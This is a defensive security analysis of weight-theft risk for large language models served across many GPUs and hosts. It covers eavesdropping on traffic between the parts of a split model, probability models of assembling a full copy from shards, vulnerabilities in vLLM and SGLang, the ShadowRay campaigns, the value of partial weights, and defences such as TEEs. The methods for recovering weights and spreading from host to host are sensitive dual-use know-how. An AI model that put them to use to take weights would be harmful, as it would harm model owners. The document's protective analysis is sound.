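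When the blocks ran in high precision, the reconstruction's typical error was below 1%, and for six Qwen layers it was below one part in 100,000. At the lower precisions that serving systems often use, the typical error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no run reproduced all the stored weights. Shi and Fu queried each block directly, and they describe doing this through a model's public interface as an unsolved problem.

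### Traffic inside a serving unit

The GPUs of one serving unit exchange much more revealing data than the prefill and decode pools do. Each way of splitting a model sends something different:

| Traffic | Example | Amount per token | What an eavesdropper sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache from prefill to decode | Llama 3.1 70B | 328 KB | Keys and values without the inputs |
| Partial sums under TP | Llama 3.1 70B, from each GPU | About 2.6 MB | One GPU's share of each block's output |
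| Hidden states under PP | Llama 3.1 70B, between two stages | About 16 KB | The input or output of a whole stage |
| Routed tokens under EP | DeepSeek-V3 | Up to about 10 MB | The input and output of individual experts |

The TP figure assumes two all-reduces per layer. Real traffic also depends on how the GPUs add up their results. Some EP traffic never leaves the host because the needed expert is on the same machine.

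#### Tensor parallelism

Under tensor parallelism, the hidden states are the same on every GPU after each all-reduce, so an intruder on one GPU can read the input to the next block. If there are only two GPUs, the intruder can also subtract the compromised GPU's partial sum from the total to get the other GPU's, which gives them the inputs and outputs of weights the compromised GPU doesn't hold. With eight GPUs, the intruder may get only the sum of the other seven, which is much harder to separate. In a one-host unit, this traffic stays on the links inside the machine, and an intruder who can read it can probably read the weights as well.

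#### Pipeline parallelism

The hidden states that pass between pipeline stages reveal the prompt too. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states, and gives a method for recovering the exact prompt from the hidden states of all its tokens at a single layer. The method tries candidate tokens one at a time, like the collision attack, so the attacker needs the weights up to that layer. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes that any system that stores or sends hidden states is handling a functionally complete copy of the user's input.

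Hidden states reveal more to an eavesdropper who also has KV caches. Suppose the eavesdropper records the hidden states that enter a pipeline stage and the keys and values that the stage's first layer sends to the decode pool. The keys and values are the hidden states multiplied by two weight matrices, after a simple normalisation step and, for the keys, a known rotation that encodes position. The eavesdropper can therefore solve for both matrices, which together have about 17 million weights in Llama 3.1 70B. A prefill pipeline with eight stages has seven boundaries, so the eavesdropper could get about 117 million weights this way, or 0.17% of the model. The eavesdropper couldn't do the same for the other layers in each stage, because their inputs aren't sent over the network.

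#### Expert parallelism

Expert parallelism exposes the largest share of the weights to this kind of analysis. In the test by Licker and colleagues, a GPU sends each token to eight experts as 7,168 one-byte numbers plus some scaling factors, and each expert returns 7,168 two-byte numbers. Anyone who can read this traffic has matching inputs and outputs for individual experts. Together, the experts contain about 97% of DeepSeek-V3's weights.

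A compromised host in the unit already sends tokens to experts on other hosts, so instead of eavesdropping it could in principle send inputs of its own choice, as Shi and Fu did. The number of queries in the basic version of their method is at least four times the square of the input size, or about 205 million for one DeepSeek-V3 expert. That is roughly 4.5 TB of traffic to recover 44 MB of weights. Shi and Fu tested blocks with much smaller inputs, and the low precision of the traffic would add errors. An intruder who broke into the host that holds the expert could copy the exact weights instead.

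## How far is an attacker who controls one machine from a complete copy?

An intruder on one host of a four-host serving unit has at least a quarter of the model's weights. The other three hosts have the rest, so the protection from splitting the weights depends on how hard those hosts are to break into.

One argument for splitting a model across four machines is that a thief who controls one must still break into three more, and each break-in takes time and may set off an alarm. If defenders have an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, a thief who needs one host succeeds 80% of the time, while a thief who needs four succeeds 41% of the time (0.8^4). The thief also has to move data off four machines, which gives defenders four transfers to notice, though each is about a quarter of the size.

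The 41% assumes that every break-in is a separate gamble, which would not hold if one stolen credential opened all four hosts.

### The chance of collecting every shard

A simple model shows how much the extra machines could help. A fleet has r replicas, each spread over m hosts in numbered positions. If m is 4, the host in position 1 might hold the first quarter of every weight matrix, the host in position 2 the next quarter, and so on. While the same weights are in service, an attacker gets into each host independently with probability q.

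Take 50 replicas of four hosts each, or 200 hosts, and let q be 1%. The chance of getting into all four hosts of one particular unit is q^m, or one in 100 million. The chance of doing so for at least one of the 50 units is about one in two million. But the thief doesn't need four hosts from the same unit. If all the replicas divide the model in the same way, the 50 hosts in position 1 hold exactly the same weights, so any of them will do. The thief needs one host in each position, from any mix of units:

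1. The attacker fails on all r hosts in a given position with probability (1 − q)^r. Here that is 0.99^50, or 60.5%.
2. The attacker therefore gets at least one host in that position with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r, or 39.5%.
3. The attacker gets at least one host in every position with probability (1 − (1 − q)^r)^m, or 2.4%.

That is nearly 50,000 times the chance of taking a whole unit, but still far below the 87% (1 − 0.99^200) that would apply if each of the 200 hosts held the whole model.

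All of these numbers are illustrative. The 1% makes the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate of how often intruders get into GPU hosts.

The benefit of splitting shrinks as a fleet grows, because each position then has more hosts. With the same q and four hosts per unit, the chance of a complete copy is 0.008% for 10 replicas, 2.4% for 50 and 56% for 200.

An attacker who controls one host needs only the other three positions. In the 50-replica fleet, the chance of having those too is 0.395^3, or about 6%. An attacker who could choose which hosts to attack next would need three more hosts, while one who got into hosts at random would need about eight in total, because some would hold a position the attacker already had.

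The model overstates the risk by counting together hosts that different thieves have broken into, even if the thieves never share what they took. It also understates the risk by treating break-ins as random, whereas a determined thief would go after the missing positions.

#### Mixing shards from different layouts

A thief can combine weights from replicas that split the model differently. LMSYS's four-stage prefill layout for DeepSeek-V4-Pro puts a quarter of the layers on each host, and its PP2-TP8 decode layout puts half of them on each. A thief could therefore get the whole model from one decode host with the first half of the layers and two prefill hosts with the third and fourth quarters.

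If a fleet had 100 hosts in each pool and q were 1%, a thief would have an 18% chance of getting a complete copy. The decode hosts alone would give a 16% chance and the prefill hosts alone about 0.2%, so almost all the risk comes from the decode pool, which has the smaller units.

Expert load balancing complicates the calculation because hosts in the same position of different units may hold different experts, so the attacker has to count experts instead of hosts. The attacker also doesn't need to control all the hosts at once, since a saved shard stays useful as long as the fleet serves the same version of the weights.

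### A single failure that opens every host

The model so far leaves out any event that gives an attacker all the hosts at once, such as the theft of an administrator's credentials or a flaw in software that every host runs. Let c be the probability of such a common cause. The chance of a complete copy becomes

c + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − q)^r)^m

With c at 5%, also an illustrative figure, the 2.4% rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.024, or about 7%. The table applies the formula to 200 hosts with q at 1%:

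| Hosts per copy | Replicas | Independent break-ins only | With a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 87% | 87% |
| 2 | 100 | 40% | 43% |
| 4 | 50 | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| 8 | 25 | 0.0006% | 5.0% |

Going from four hosts per copy to eight cuts the independent risk by a factor of about 4,000, but the total only falls from 7.3% to 5.0%. Splitting the model across more hosts cannot bring the total below c. With eight hosts per copy, halving c would halve the total risk, but halving q would barely change it.

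Because of the common cause, finding one compromised host also makes it much more likely that the whole fleet is compromised. With these numbers, any given host has a 5% chance of being compromised along with all the others and just under a 1% chance of being compromised separately. If an operator inspects one host at random and finds an intruder, the chance that the whole fleet is compromised is about 84%.

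### What the hosts in a cluster have in common

The size of c depends on how much the hosts share, and in the published examples they share a lot. In one from SGLang, two prefill hosts and two decode hosts serve DeepSeek-R1. All four run the same container image, a package of the program and everything it needs. If someone tampers with that image, all four run the altered code.

Each container also runs in privileged mode, which gives it nearly full control of its host, and mounts the directory with the model's files. Although each copy in GPU memory is split across two hosts, an intruder in any one container could read the whole model from that directory, so m in the formula would be 1. The example is a template for an open model, and an operator with secret weights would have good reason to change it.

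Similarly, the prefill and decode workers in NVIDIA's Dynamo example use the same image, model storage volume and access token. The front end has no GPU, but it also mounts the volume, so it can read the model's files.

Schedulers are another common way for an attacker to get from one machine to the others. vLLM can use Ray, an open-source framework for running programs across many machines, to start its ranks on several hosts. vLLM's operator guide, *Security*, treats a whole Ray cluster as "a single trust domain". Under Ray's security model, anyone who can connect to a cluster can run code on any machine in it, so an intruder with that access could collect every shard, host by host.

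vLLM also copies the environment variables of its controlling process to remote workers, apart from a few that it always leaves out and any that the operator excludes. These variables often contain storage keys and access tokens. An intruder on one worker may therefore find a credential that opens the checkpoint store. Operators can prevent this by listing the variables to hold back or by supplying the credentials in another way.

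An intrusion can also spread through a cache directory. vLLM saves compiled code in one and reloads it without checking whether anyone has changed it. If several hosts mount the same cache, an intruder on one that can write to it may be able to run code on the others.

### Flaws in the traffic between workers

Serving hosts constantly exchange control messages, caches and partial results, and the software often doesn't check who sent them. vLLM describes all communication between its hosts as insecure by default and tells operators to put them on an isolated network. PyTorch, the machine-learning library that carries much of this traffic, sends messages unencrypted, accepts connections from anywhere, and leaves out authorisation for speed.

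Researchers reported a series of flaws in this traffic in 2025 and 2026. Most involve pickle, a Python format for packing data so that another program can load it. According to CERT/CC, a US government-funded centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, a pickle file can contain instructions as well as data, and the receiving program carries them out when it unpacks the file. Anyone who can get such a file to a serving engine can run commands on the engine's host and read whatever the engine can read, including the weights it holds.

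The table lists six of the flaws by their numbers in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The details come from two entries in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2025-32444 Detail* and *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*; the bulletin *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) from Red Hat, which sells products built on vLLM; and CERT/CC, including its *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026).

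| Flaw | Component | What an attacker had to reach | Machines exposed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32444 | vLLM's KV transfer through Mooncake, a separate transfer program | A message port open on all of the host's networks | Hosts that use Mooncake | Version 0.8.5 |
| CVE-2025-47277 | An experimental KV transfer method in vLLM's old engine | A port that the operator meant to keep on a private network | Hosts also connected to other networks | Version 0.8.5 |
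| CVE-2025-30165 | Messages for multi-host tensor parallelism in vLLM's old engine | The unit's primary host, or the network between the hosts | The unit's other hosts | None for the old engine; the new one is unaffected |
| CVE-2026-3060 | SGLang's link to separate encoder machines | The feature's message port | Hosts with the feature switched on | Version 0.5.10 |
| CVE-2026-14890 | SGLang's backup system for experts | A message port on an external network address | Hosts with the backup system switched on | No patch when CERT/CC published on 16 July 2026 |
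| CVE-2026-15978 | SGLang's commands for sending out weights | The server's interface, if the operator had set no API keys | The server and all the model's weights | No patch when CERT/CC published on 30 July 2026 |

#### From one host to the rest of the unit

CVE-2025-30165 is the vulnerability most relevant to models split across hosts. The primary host sent instructions to the other hosts in the unit, which unpacked them with pickle. According to NVD, an attacker who controlled the primary could use this to take over the other hosts. That would give the attacker the remaining shards.

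vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix the flaw. The repair would have been invasive, they had already switched the old engine off by default, and they didn't expect tensor parallelism across several hosts to be common. Models that need several hosts are the ones that splitting is supposed to protect, though, and an operator who still used the old engine would have had only the isolated network to rely on.

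GitLab's *CVE-2025-30202* (2025) describes another weakness in the same channel, which let any machine that could connect to the primary host receive the internal data that the primary broadcast to the other hosts.

#### Settings that did not do what operators expected

An operator who set vLLM to carry the KV cache over a private network, as advised, could still be exposed. MITRE's catalogue entry *CVE-2025-47277* (2025) explains that PyTorch's connection service listens on every network, regardless of the address the operator set. vLLM now forces the service to listen only on the private network.

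The flaw affected few installations. Red Hat lists four conditions that an installation had to meet to be vulnerable, including the old engine and a host on more than one network, and advises against using the feature in production. Three parties reported the flaw independently, so it was not especially hard to find.

vLLM had to repair its Mooncake integration twice within about two months. OSV's *CVE-2025-29783* (2025) records a flaw that let attackers run code on deployments using Mooncake to share caches across hosts, which version 0.8.0 fixed. CVE-2025-32444 was still open in the versions from 0.8.0 to 0.8.4.

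#### SGLang's repeated problems

Encoder machines hold none of the language model's weights, but CVE-2026-3060 suggests that an attacker who controlled one could have moved to a machine that holds them. CERT/CC's list of affected files includes the code that receives the encoder's output. That code would normally run on the machines with the language model, and the attacker would have needed to be able to reach its port.

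An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-15978 in SGLang without running code on any host. SGLang has commands that make an engine send its weights elsewhere, which is useful in reinforcement learning. CERT/CC reports that a remote attacker could use these commands to obtain all the weights from a server without API keys. Its note also describes a flaw that returned the server's API keys to callers when the operator had set only an administrator key. If an operator uses one key for the whole fleet, a single leak would give access to every server.

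In May 2026, after the March fixes, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described another pickle flaw, this time in the part of SGLang that generates images and video. CERT/CC had received no response from the maintainers. By July the maintainers had begun to replace pickle with a safer format, but pickle was still the default.

#### Copied code

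Projects can also have the same flaw because they share code. Lumelsky (2025) reports in *ShadowMQ* that vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's server all unpacked pickle messages from unauthenticated connections. Developers had copied entire files from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Lumelsky works for Oligo Security, which sells software to detect such attacks, but the maintainers' fixes support the finding.

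An operator who ran vLLM for prefill and SGLang for decode would therefore have had less independence between the pools than you would expect from two different engines. Within a serving unit, the hosts normally run the same version of the same engine, so a flaw in it affects all of them.

The repairs differ in how well they contain an intruder. NVIDIA added a cryptographic check that the sender of a message has the right key. This stops outsiders, but the workers need the key to talk to one another, so an intruder who takes over a worker can probably use it. Modular replaced pickle with a format that carries only data, which removes this way of running code even when the sender is a compromised worker.

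### Attacks in practice

The vLLM and SGLang advisories report what researchers found, and none mentions an actual attack. MITRE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) lists exploitation as "none", but that assessment was made the day after publication. Attackers can exploit a flaw long afterward, and a theft of weights might go unreported.

MITRE's *ShadowRay* describes a campaign against Ray clusters at education, cryptocurrency, biopharmaceutical and other organisations from September 2023 to March 2024. The attackers used a Ray interface that accepts jobs without authentication. Ray's developers dispute that this is a vulnerability, because they intend Ray only for strictly controlled networks.

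*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), also from Oligo Security, describes a campaign observed in November 2025 in which a new group used the same weakness. After getting into a cluster through one exposed interface, the attackers used Ray to list all the working machines and run their program on each one, so they needed no further flaws to spread. They used the machines mainly to mine cryptocurrency, but the same access would have let them read weights from any host in the cluster.

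The campaign also gives reason to doubt that defenders would notice a thief who needs several hosts. The attackers kept their processor use to about 60%, gave their programs the names of ordinary system services and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the operation may have run since September 2024, more than a year before they described it.

These victims were easy targets because they had left Ray open to the internet. More than 200,000 Ray servers were exposed this way, although some were researchers' decoys. A developer with secret weights would presumably keep its clusters off the public internet, so the campaigns are weak evidence of how often an intruder would get in. They do show that an intruder can gain control of every host in a cluster from one entry point.

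### What an isolated network leaves open

vLLM advises operators to put serving hosts on a dedicated network and to block all incoming connections except those to the port that takes users' requests. Internal ports should accept connections only from trusted machines. It also recommends a proxy server in front of the engine that passes on only approved commands, because vLLM's API key doesn't protect all of them. Without a proxy, someone who can reach the server may be able to pause it or change its weights without a key.

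This would have kept outsiders away from most of the ports in the table. But a serving host has to process users' requests, and some of them can make it contact other machines. For example, vLLM can fetch an image from a web address that a user supplies. NVD's *CVE-2026-24779* describes a flaw, fixed in version 0.14.1, that let users get around the restrictions on those addresses and make the server send requests to the internal network. The vLLM project also warns that its optional demonstration tool for running model-written code doesn't isolate that code from the network by default, so the code might be able to reach PyTorch's internal ports.

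Isolation also does nothing about an intruder who already controls one of the hosts, because the other hosts on the network accept its messages. To include this in the model, let s be the probability that an intruder on one host can take over the rest of its serving unit. A complete copy then requires only one successful break-in that spreads, and with 200 hosts the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − qs)^200

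This route can undo most of what splitting achieved, again with q at 1% and no common cause:

| How an intrusion spreads | Chance of a complete copy by this route alone |
|---|---|
| Always, from any host (s = 100%) | 87% |
| Always, but only from each unit's primary host | 39% |
| In one case in ten, from any host (s = 10%) | 18% |
| In one case in a hundred, from any host (s = 1%) | 2% |

If an intrusion always spreads, the risk is the same as if every host held the whole model. The second row corresponds to CVE-2025-30165, where an attacker could start from any of 50 primary hosts. This route adds more risk than the 2.4% from collecting shards through independent break-ins unless s is about 1% or lower.

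## How useful is part of a model's weights?

An intruder who breaks into only one host of a serving unit gets part of the model. Unlike a secret share, that part contains real weights.

### Shards and secret shares

Additive secret sharing hides a number by splitting it into random parts that add up to it. Two machines can split the first column of the 4×4 matrix from the tensor-parallel example, (1, 2, 0, 1), using arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each result, so that 7 + 4 gives 1. Machine A stores four random digits, and machine B stores the digits that must be added to them to get the weights.

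| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A's share | 7 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Machine B's share | 4 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Last digit of the sum | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A thief who steals machine A's share learns nothing about the column. The share's first digit is 7, but the first weight could be anything from 0 to 9, because each possible weight matches exactly one digit on machine B and all ten digits are equally likely. With four machines, three stolen shares also reveal nothing. Under a column split, by contrast, GPU A stores the actual weights (1, 2, 0, 1), so a thief who copies its memory knows half of the matrix.

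Machines can compute with shares. For the activations (1, 2, 1, 3), machine A gets 34 and machine B gets 44. The last digits, 4 and 4, add up to the correct output, 8. But this only works if both machines know the activations. If they also learned the outputs, which the next layer needs, each could solve for the weights after enough tokens, as an eavesdropper could. The activations therefore have to be shared too, and each product becomes

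(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ + w₂x₂

The two middle terms each need one number from each machine, and neither machine may reveal its number to the other. Multi-party protocols compute these terms by exchanging masked values, which requires network traffic and random data prepared in advance. Other steps, such as the softmax function in attention, need even more of both.

*FuseFSS* (2026) reports that two servers with one GPU each took 3.0 seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-large, a model of about 340 million weights. The servers exchanged 2.4 GB of data and used 37 GB of one-time keys.

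Larger models are far slower. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that most tests of such systems stop at models the size of BERT, and that one of them, PUMA, needed about five minutes per token to run a seven-billion-weight model on three machines. At that speed, a 300-token answer takes 25 hours. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports about eight minutes per token for another system on ordinary processors.

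Secret sharing also takes more memory, because each share is at least as big as the weights it hides. Four machines with shares of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would each have to hold at least 865 GB, so splitting the model this way would not reduce the memory each machine needs.

### Some of the experts

In a two-host unit that serves V4-Pro with expert parallelism and DP attention, each host has the router, the attention weights, the shared experts and 192 of the 384 routed experts in every layer. A thief with one host's weights could run them as a model by making the router ignore the missing experts and send each token to the highest-scoring ones that remain.

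Developers do much the same to save memory. Expert pruning deletes some of the routed experts and leaves attention and the shared experts unchanged (*Prune, Don't Merge*, 2026). In *REAP the Experts* (2025), Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues removed half of the experts from Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model. Its average coding score fell only from 63.1% to 62.4%, and it fixed slightly more real software bugs. Its scores fell further on using software tools (66.6% to 56.4%) and on multiple-choice questions (78.0% to 64.3%).

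In these results, half a model appears to code nearly as well as the whole one, but the pruners chose which half to keep, which a thief can't do. Lasby and colleagues ran the full model on calibration text, measured how much each expert contributed when the router picked it, and deleted the experts that contributed least. When they instead kept the half of the experts that the router picked most often, Kimi K2's coding score fell to 5.6% and it fixed none of the bugs.

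When Lasby and colleagues calibrated compression on general web text instead of code, several compressed models could no longer write coherent code.

Test scores can also fail to show damage from pruning. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a newer method that scored 2.1 to 5.6 points higher than REAP on nine reasoning tests. The paper still reports changes in the variety and formatting of the pruned models' answers and in how the answers ended.

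#### Chosen and random experts

A thief gets whatever weights the compromised hosts held, so removing experts at random approximates theft better than careful pruning does. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) and *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) report tests of both. In the table, the chosen experts are REAP's selection for the first paper and Zhang's own selection for the second.

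| Source | Model | Experts kept | Test | Whole model | Chosen experts | Random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markovic-Voronov and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 50% | Competition maths | 97.6% | 96.1% | 0.6% |
| Markovic-Voronov and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 75% | Coding | 66.7% | 64.7% | 0% |
| Markovic-Voronov and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 50% | Competition maths | 97.9% | 96.6% | 27.1% |
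| Markovic-Voronov and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | Coding | 65.3% | 64.2% | 22.4% |
| Markovic-Voronov and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | 50% | School maths | 47.6% | 11.5% | 3.1% |
| Zhang | Qwen3-30B | 80% | Average of seven tests | 82.9% | 82.4% | 50.4% |
| Zhang | Qwen3-30B | 60% | Average of seven tests | 82.9% | 81.3% | 28.8% |

By this evidence, an arbitrary half of Qwen3-235B's experts would be almost useless to a thief, although a pruner can choose a half that works nearly as well as the whole model.

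Part of the reason may be that a few experts are indispensable. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found ten such experts among the roughly 15,000 in DeepSeek-R1. These experts produce extremely large outputs that attention in later layers depends on. Removing them cut the model's average score on five maths, science and coding tests from 75.6% to 1.8%, while removing random experts left it at 75.5%. A random half of the experts would contain all ten about once in 1,000 tries.

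#### What happens when hosts are missing

The experiment that most resembles a partial theft of the weights is in *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Huawei. They tested whether a service could keep running after losing the experts on a failed chip. They made DeepSeek-V3's router ignore the same experts in every layer, dropping either experts at regular intervals, such as every second one, or the experts that each test used most. The table gives the average over ten tests, nearly all multiple-choice, and also shows the school maths test separately.

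| Experts missing | Average, regular intervals | School maths, regular intervals | Average, most-used | School maths, most-used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 64.1% | 68.3% | 64.1% |
| 1/32 | 67.9% | 63.5% | 68.1% | 65.0% |
| 1/16 | 67.8% | 63.7% | 67.5% | 61.6% |
| 1/8 | 66.8% | 58.9% | 66.3% | 54.0% |
| 1/4 | 64.1% | 53.4% | 62.5% | 31.8% |
| 1/2 | 63.1% | 52.3% | 54.2% | 11.1% |

In DeepSeek's fleet of early 2025, a thief with 16 of the 18 hosts in a decode unit would have been missing at most an eighth of the experts. A thief with three of the four hosts in a prefill unit would have been missing between 16% and 28%. On these figures, either thief would have had a somewhat weaker model that still worked. If a damaged model is good enough, a thief therefore needs fewer hosts than the smallest set that holds all the weights.

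DeepSeek-V3 held up much better without half of its experts than the Qwen models did. Shared experts may help, since they process every token no matter which other experts the thief is missing. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5-Air have shared experts, but Qwen3 and Mixtral do not.

The tests also differ. As Lasby and colleagues point out, a model can take a multiple-choice test without generating any text, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it writes long answers. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, and Su and colleagues found that further training does not change which experts are indispensable. Dropping every second expert almost certainly removed some of the indispensable ones, so a thief with the same half might have a model that can pass a multiple-choice test but can't work through a long problem.

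Load balancing could help the thief a little, because the busiest experts have duplicates and are less likely to be missing from a nearly complete set.

### A slice of every matrix

A thief who steals one tensor-parallel shard gets a narrower model, typically with some of the attention heads in every layer and some of the neurons (intermediate values) in every feed-forward block. In the 4×4 example, a thief with only GPU A's rows would compute (5, 2, 2, 3) instead of (8, 11, 6, 9). Every layer would pass a wrong result to another incomplete layer. For the same fraction of the weights, this probably degrades the model more than missing experts would, because a thief with an expert-parallel shard has intact attention layers and whole experts.

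Pruning neurons also gives an optimistic estimate of how useful part of a model's weights is. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) removed neurons inside the experts of six models, after estimating each neuron's importance from 128 texts in each of eleven subject areas. With three quarters of the neurons left, one model kept about 96% of its performance across 13 tests, nearly the same as with REAP. Tensor parallelism divides neurons by position rather than importance, and it also divides the attention heads. Given the results with random experts, an arbitrary three quarters may not work as well.

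### Some of the layers

When a model is split by pipeline parallelism, a thief who steals part of it gets whole layers. A thief with the first half of the layers can process a prompt but can't turn the result into words, while one with the second half can produce words but has no suitable input.

Neighbouring layers partly overlap in function, which makes small gaps easier to fill. When a machine fails during training, *All is Not Lost* (2025) replaces the lost pipeline stage with an average of the stages on either side, and further training repairs the damage. The test model had 500 million weights. The first and last stages have only one neighbour, so they need a different method. A thief with half of a model would also be missing far more than one stage.

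A thief can also keep the stolen layers and retrain the rest. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), researchers measured a chip's power use to extract the weights of small image-recognition networks. From the deepest network, with 21 layers, they recovered the early layers but not all the later ones, even with 200,000 measurements. They then reset the missing layers and retrained the network. The more layers they had, the less training data they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy.

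### Filling the gaps

The cheapest way to complete a partial set is to steal the missing shards later, from any replica.

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, analyse this attack for models that volunteers serve together, each running one pipeline stage. An attacker can leave and rejoin under a new name, hoping for a different stage each time. If the attacker controls a fraction p of the machines and the service runs R pipelines of S stages, the chance of having held every stage after T rounds is roughly

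(pRT)^S

as long as pRT is small. With four stages, waiting ten times as long makes success about 10,000 times as likely. A company's own hosts don't change hands like this, but an intruder who keeps coming back benefits from time in the same way.

Updating the weights makes older shards a poorer match for newer ones. But Lasby and colleagues found that training a base model to follow instructions changed its experts far less than the experts differed from one another, so a thief might still get some use out of a mixture of old and new shards.

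#### Retraining

Long and colleagues also measured how much retraining is needed when stolen layers don't fit together. Their defence regularly multiplies the weights on one side of each stage boundary by a random matrix and the weights on the other side by its inverse. The two matrices cancel out only if a thief takes both stages at the same time.

They scrambled Llama 3.2 1B in this way, treating each layer as a stage, and then retrained it. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, started above 60,000, about the same as an untrained model's. Reducing it to 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that level by training from scratch.

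Operators of ordinary fleets don't scramble the weights, so the 60% figure is mainly useful for cases where the stolen weights are nearly unusable as they are.

A thief can also train the missing parts to imitate the deployed model's answers (distillation). *Taylor Unswift* (2024) replaced the feed-forward weights of Llama-3-8B with random numbers and trained them on the original model's outputs. Perplexity stayed above 250, compared with 12.7 for the original. A thief who took only the attention machines' weights from a fleet that separates attention from the experts would face a similar task.

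*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) tests another kind of recovery. The researchers changed the form of Qwen3-0.6B's weights and then tried to recover an ordinary version by distillation. This took about 50 times as much compute as adapting the model to a new task, and the result was still improving when they stopped. They conclude that the compute needed is not negligible compared with training a comparable model.

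Carlini and colleagues showed that queries can also recover a model's output matrix, up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix. The typical error in their copies was otherwise below 0.0007, but the output matrix is a tiny part of a large model.

The models in these retraining and distillation tests have at most eight billion weights, a small fraction of the number in the largest models, so the percentages may not carry over to models of that size.

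#### Help from inside the unit

An intruder who is still on a serving host can collect better training data than an outsider, because the traffic inside the unit reveals some of what the missing weights computed.

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues show how a developer can use such data. After pruning, they adjusted the remaining experts until the experts' combined output was close to the full layer's. They did this for Qwen3-235B on eight H100s. With a quarter of the experts, which the researchers chose with their own method, the repaired model scored 94.7% on competition maths, compared with 97.6% for the whole model.

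However, they warn that this adjustment is unlikely to close a large gap left by pruning. A thief whose random half of the weights scores 0.6% would probably have to train the model much more.

#### A public version of the model

If a secret model was adapted from an open one, a thief who has only some of its weights can fill in the rest with the open model's. Research on protecting models on phones and laptops shows how much a public version can help. To save protected memory, some designs run only light steps inside a trusted execution environment and give the large weight matrices, in disguised form, to an ordinary GPU. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) challenged the security of such splits for on-device neural networks.

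Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, broke six newer versions. They assumed that the attacker owns the device and knows which public model the secret one is based on. The attack works in three steps:

1. The attacker records several disguised copies of the same matrix, since the protected environment changes the disguise regularly, and matches up their columns.
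2. Comparing the copies reveals the part of the disguise that changes, and the attacker subtracts it.
3. The attacker uses the public model to restore the order and scale of the columns, and then trains the result on at most 1% of the original task data.

The recovered models scored about 90% on average. An attacker with the full weights scored 91.1%, and one with only the public model and the same training data scored 62.5%. A stronger disguise reduced the attack's score to 62.2%, but Zhou and colleagues did not adapt the attack to it.

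The attacker had every weight in some form, which is more than a thief with one shard has. The tested models also had at most 1.5 billion weights. Both the attack and filling gaps from an open version depend on a public base model, so neither would work on a model that its developer trained from scratch and never released in any version.

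## Which measures reduce the number of holders, and what do they cost?

Some measures reduce the number of holders by stopping a machine, process or person from reading the weights in plaintext. Others leave the number unchanged but make it harder to reach a holder or to copy the weights out.

| Measure | Holders it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Serving the model on fewer GPUs | The GPUs and hosts that stop running it | Less capacity, unless each GPU does more work |
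| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | The hypervisor, the host's operating system and its administrators | 1% to 3% of throughput when well tuned, much more otherwise |
| Giving each host only its own shard | Disks and main memory that hold the rest of the model | Slower changes of layout |
| Larger serving units | None, though the fleet has fewer complete copies | More links between hosts |
| Separate networks and credentials | None | More administration |
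| Caps on outbound traffic | None | Limits on what the service can send out |

Only the first measure reduces the number of GPU memories that hold weights.

### How a TEE takes the host off the list

NVIDIA has offered a confidential mode on its data-centre GPUs since the H100 but publishes few details of how it works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the design by intercepting messages between the driver and an H100. The mode needs a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Combined with the key-release scheme that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, loading a secret model works like this:

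1. Small security processors on the GPU check NVIDIA's signature on the GPU's firmware before running it.
2. The GPU driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. Both sides derive separate keys from it for each kind of traffic.
3. The GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory and turns on a firewall that blocks the host from reading it.
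4. The virtual machine asks the GPU for an attestation report, a signed record of its firmware and settings. It checks the signature and compares the record with NVIDIA's reference values.
5. The virtual machine sends an attestation report about itself to the model owner's key server. The server releases the decryption key only if the report matches software that the owner has approved.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU, and places them in a buffer in ordinary memory.
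7. The GPU copies the buffer and decrypts the weights into its protected region.

The hypervisor and the host's administrators can read the buffer, but it contains only ciphertext. The threat model also includes an attacker who controls the baseboard management controller and the other devices in the machine.

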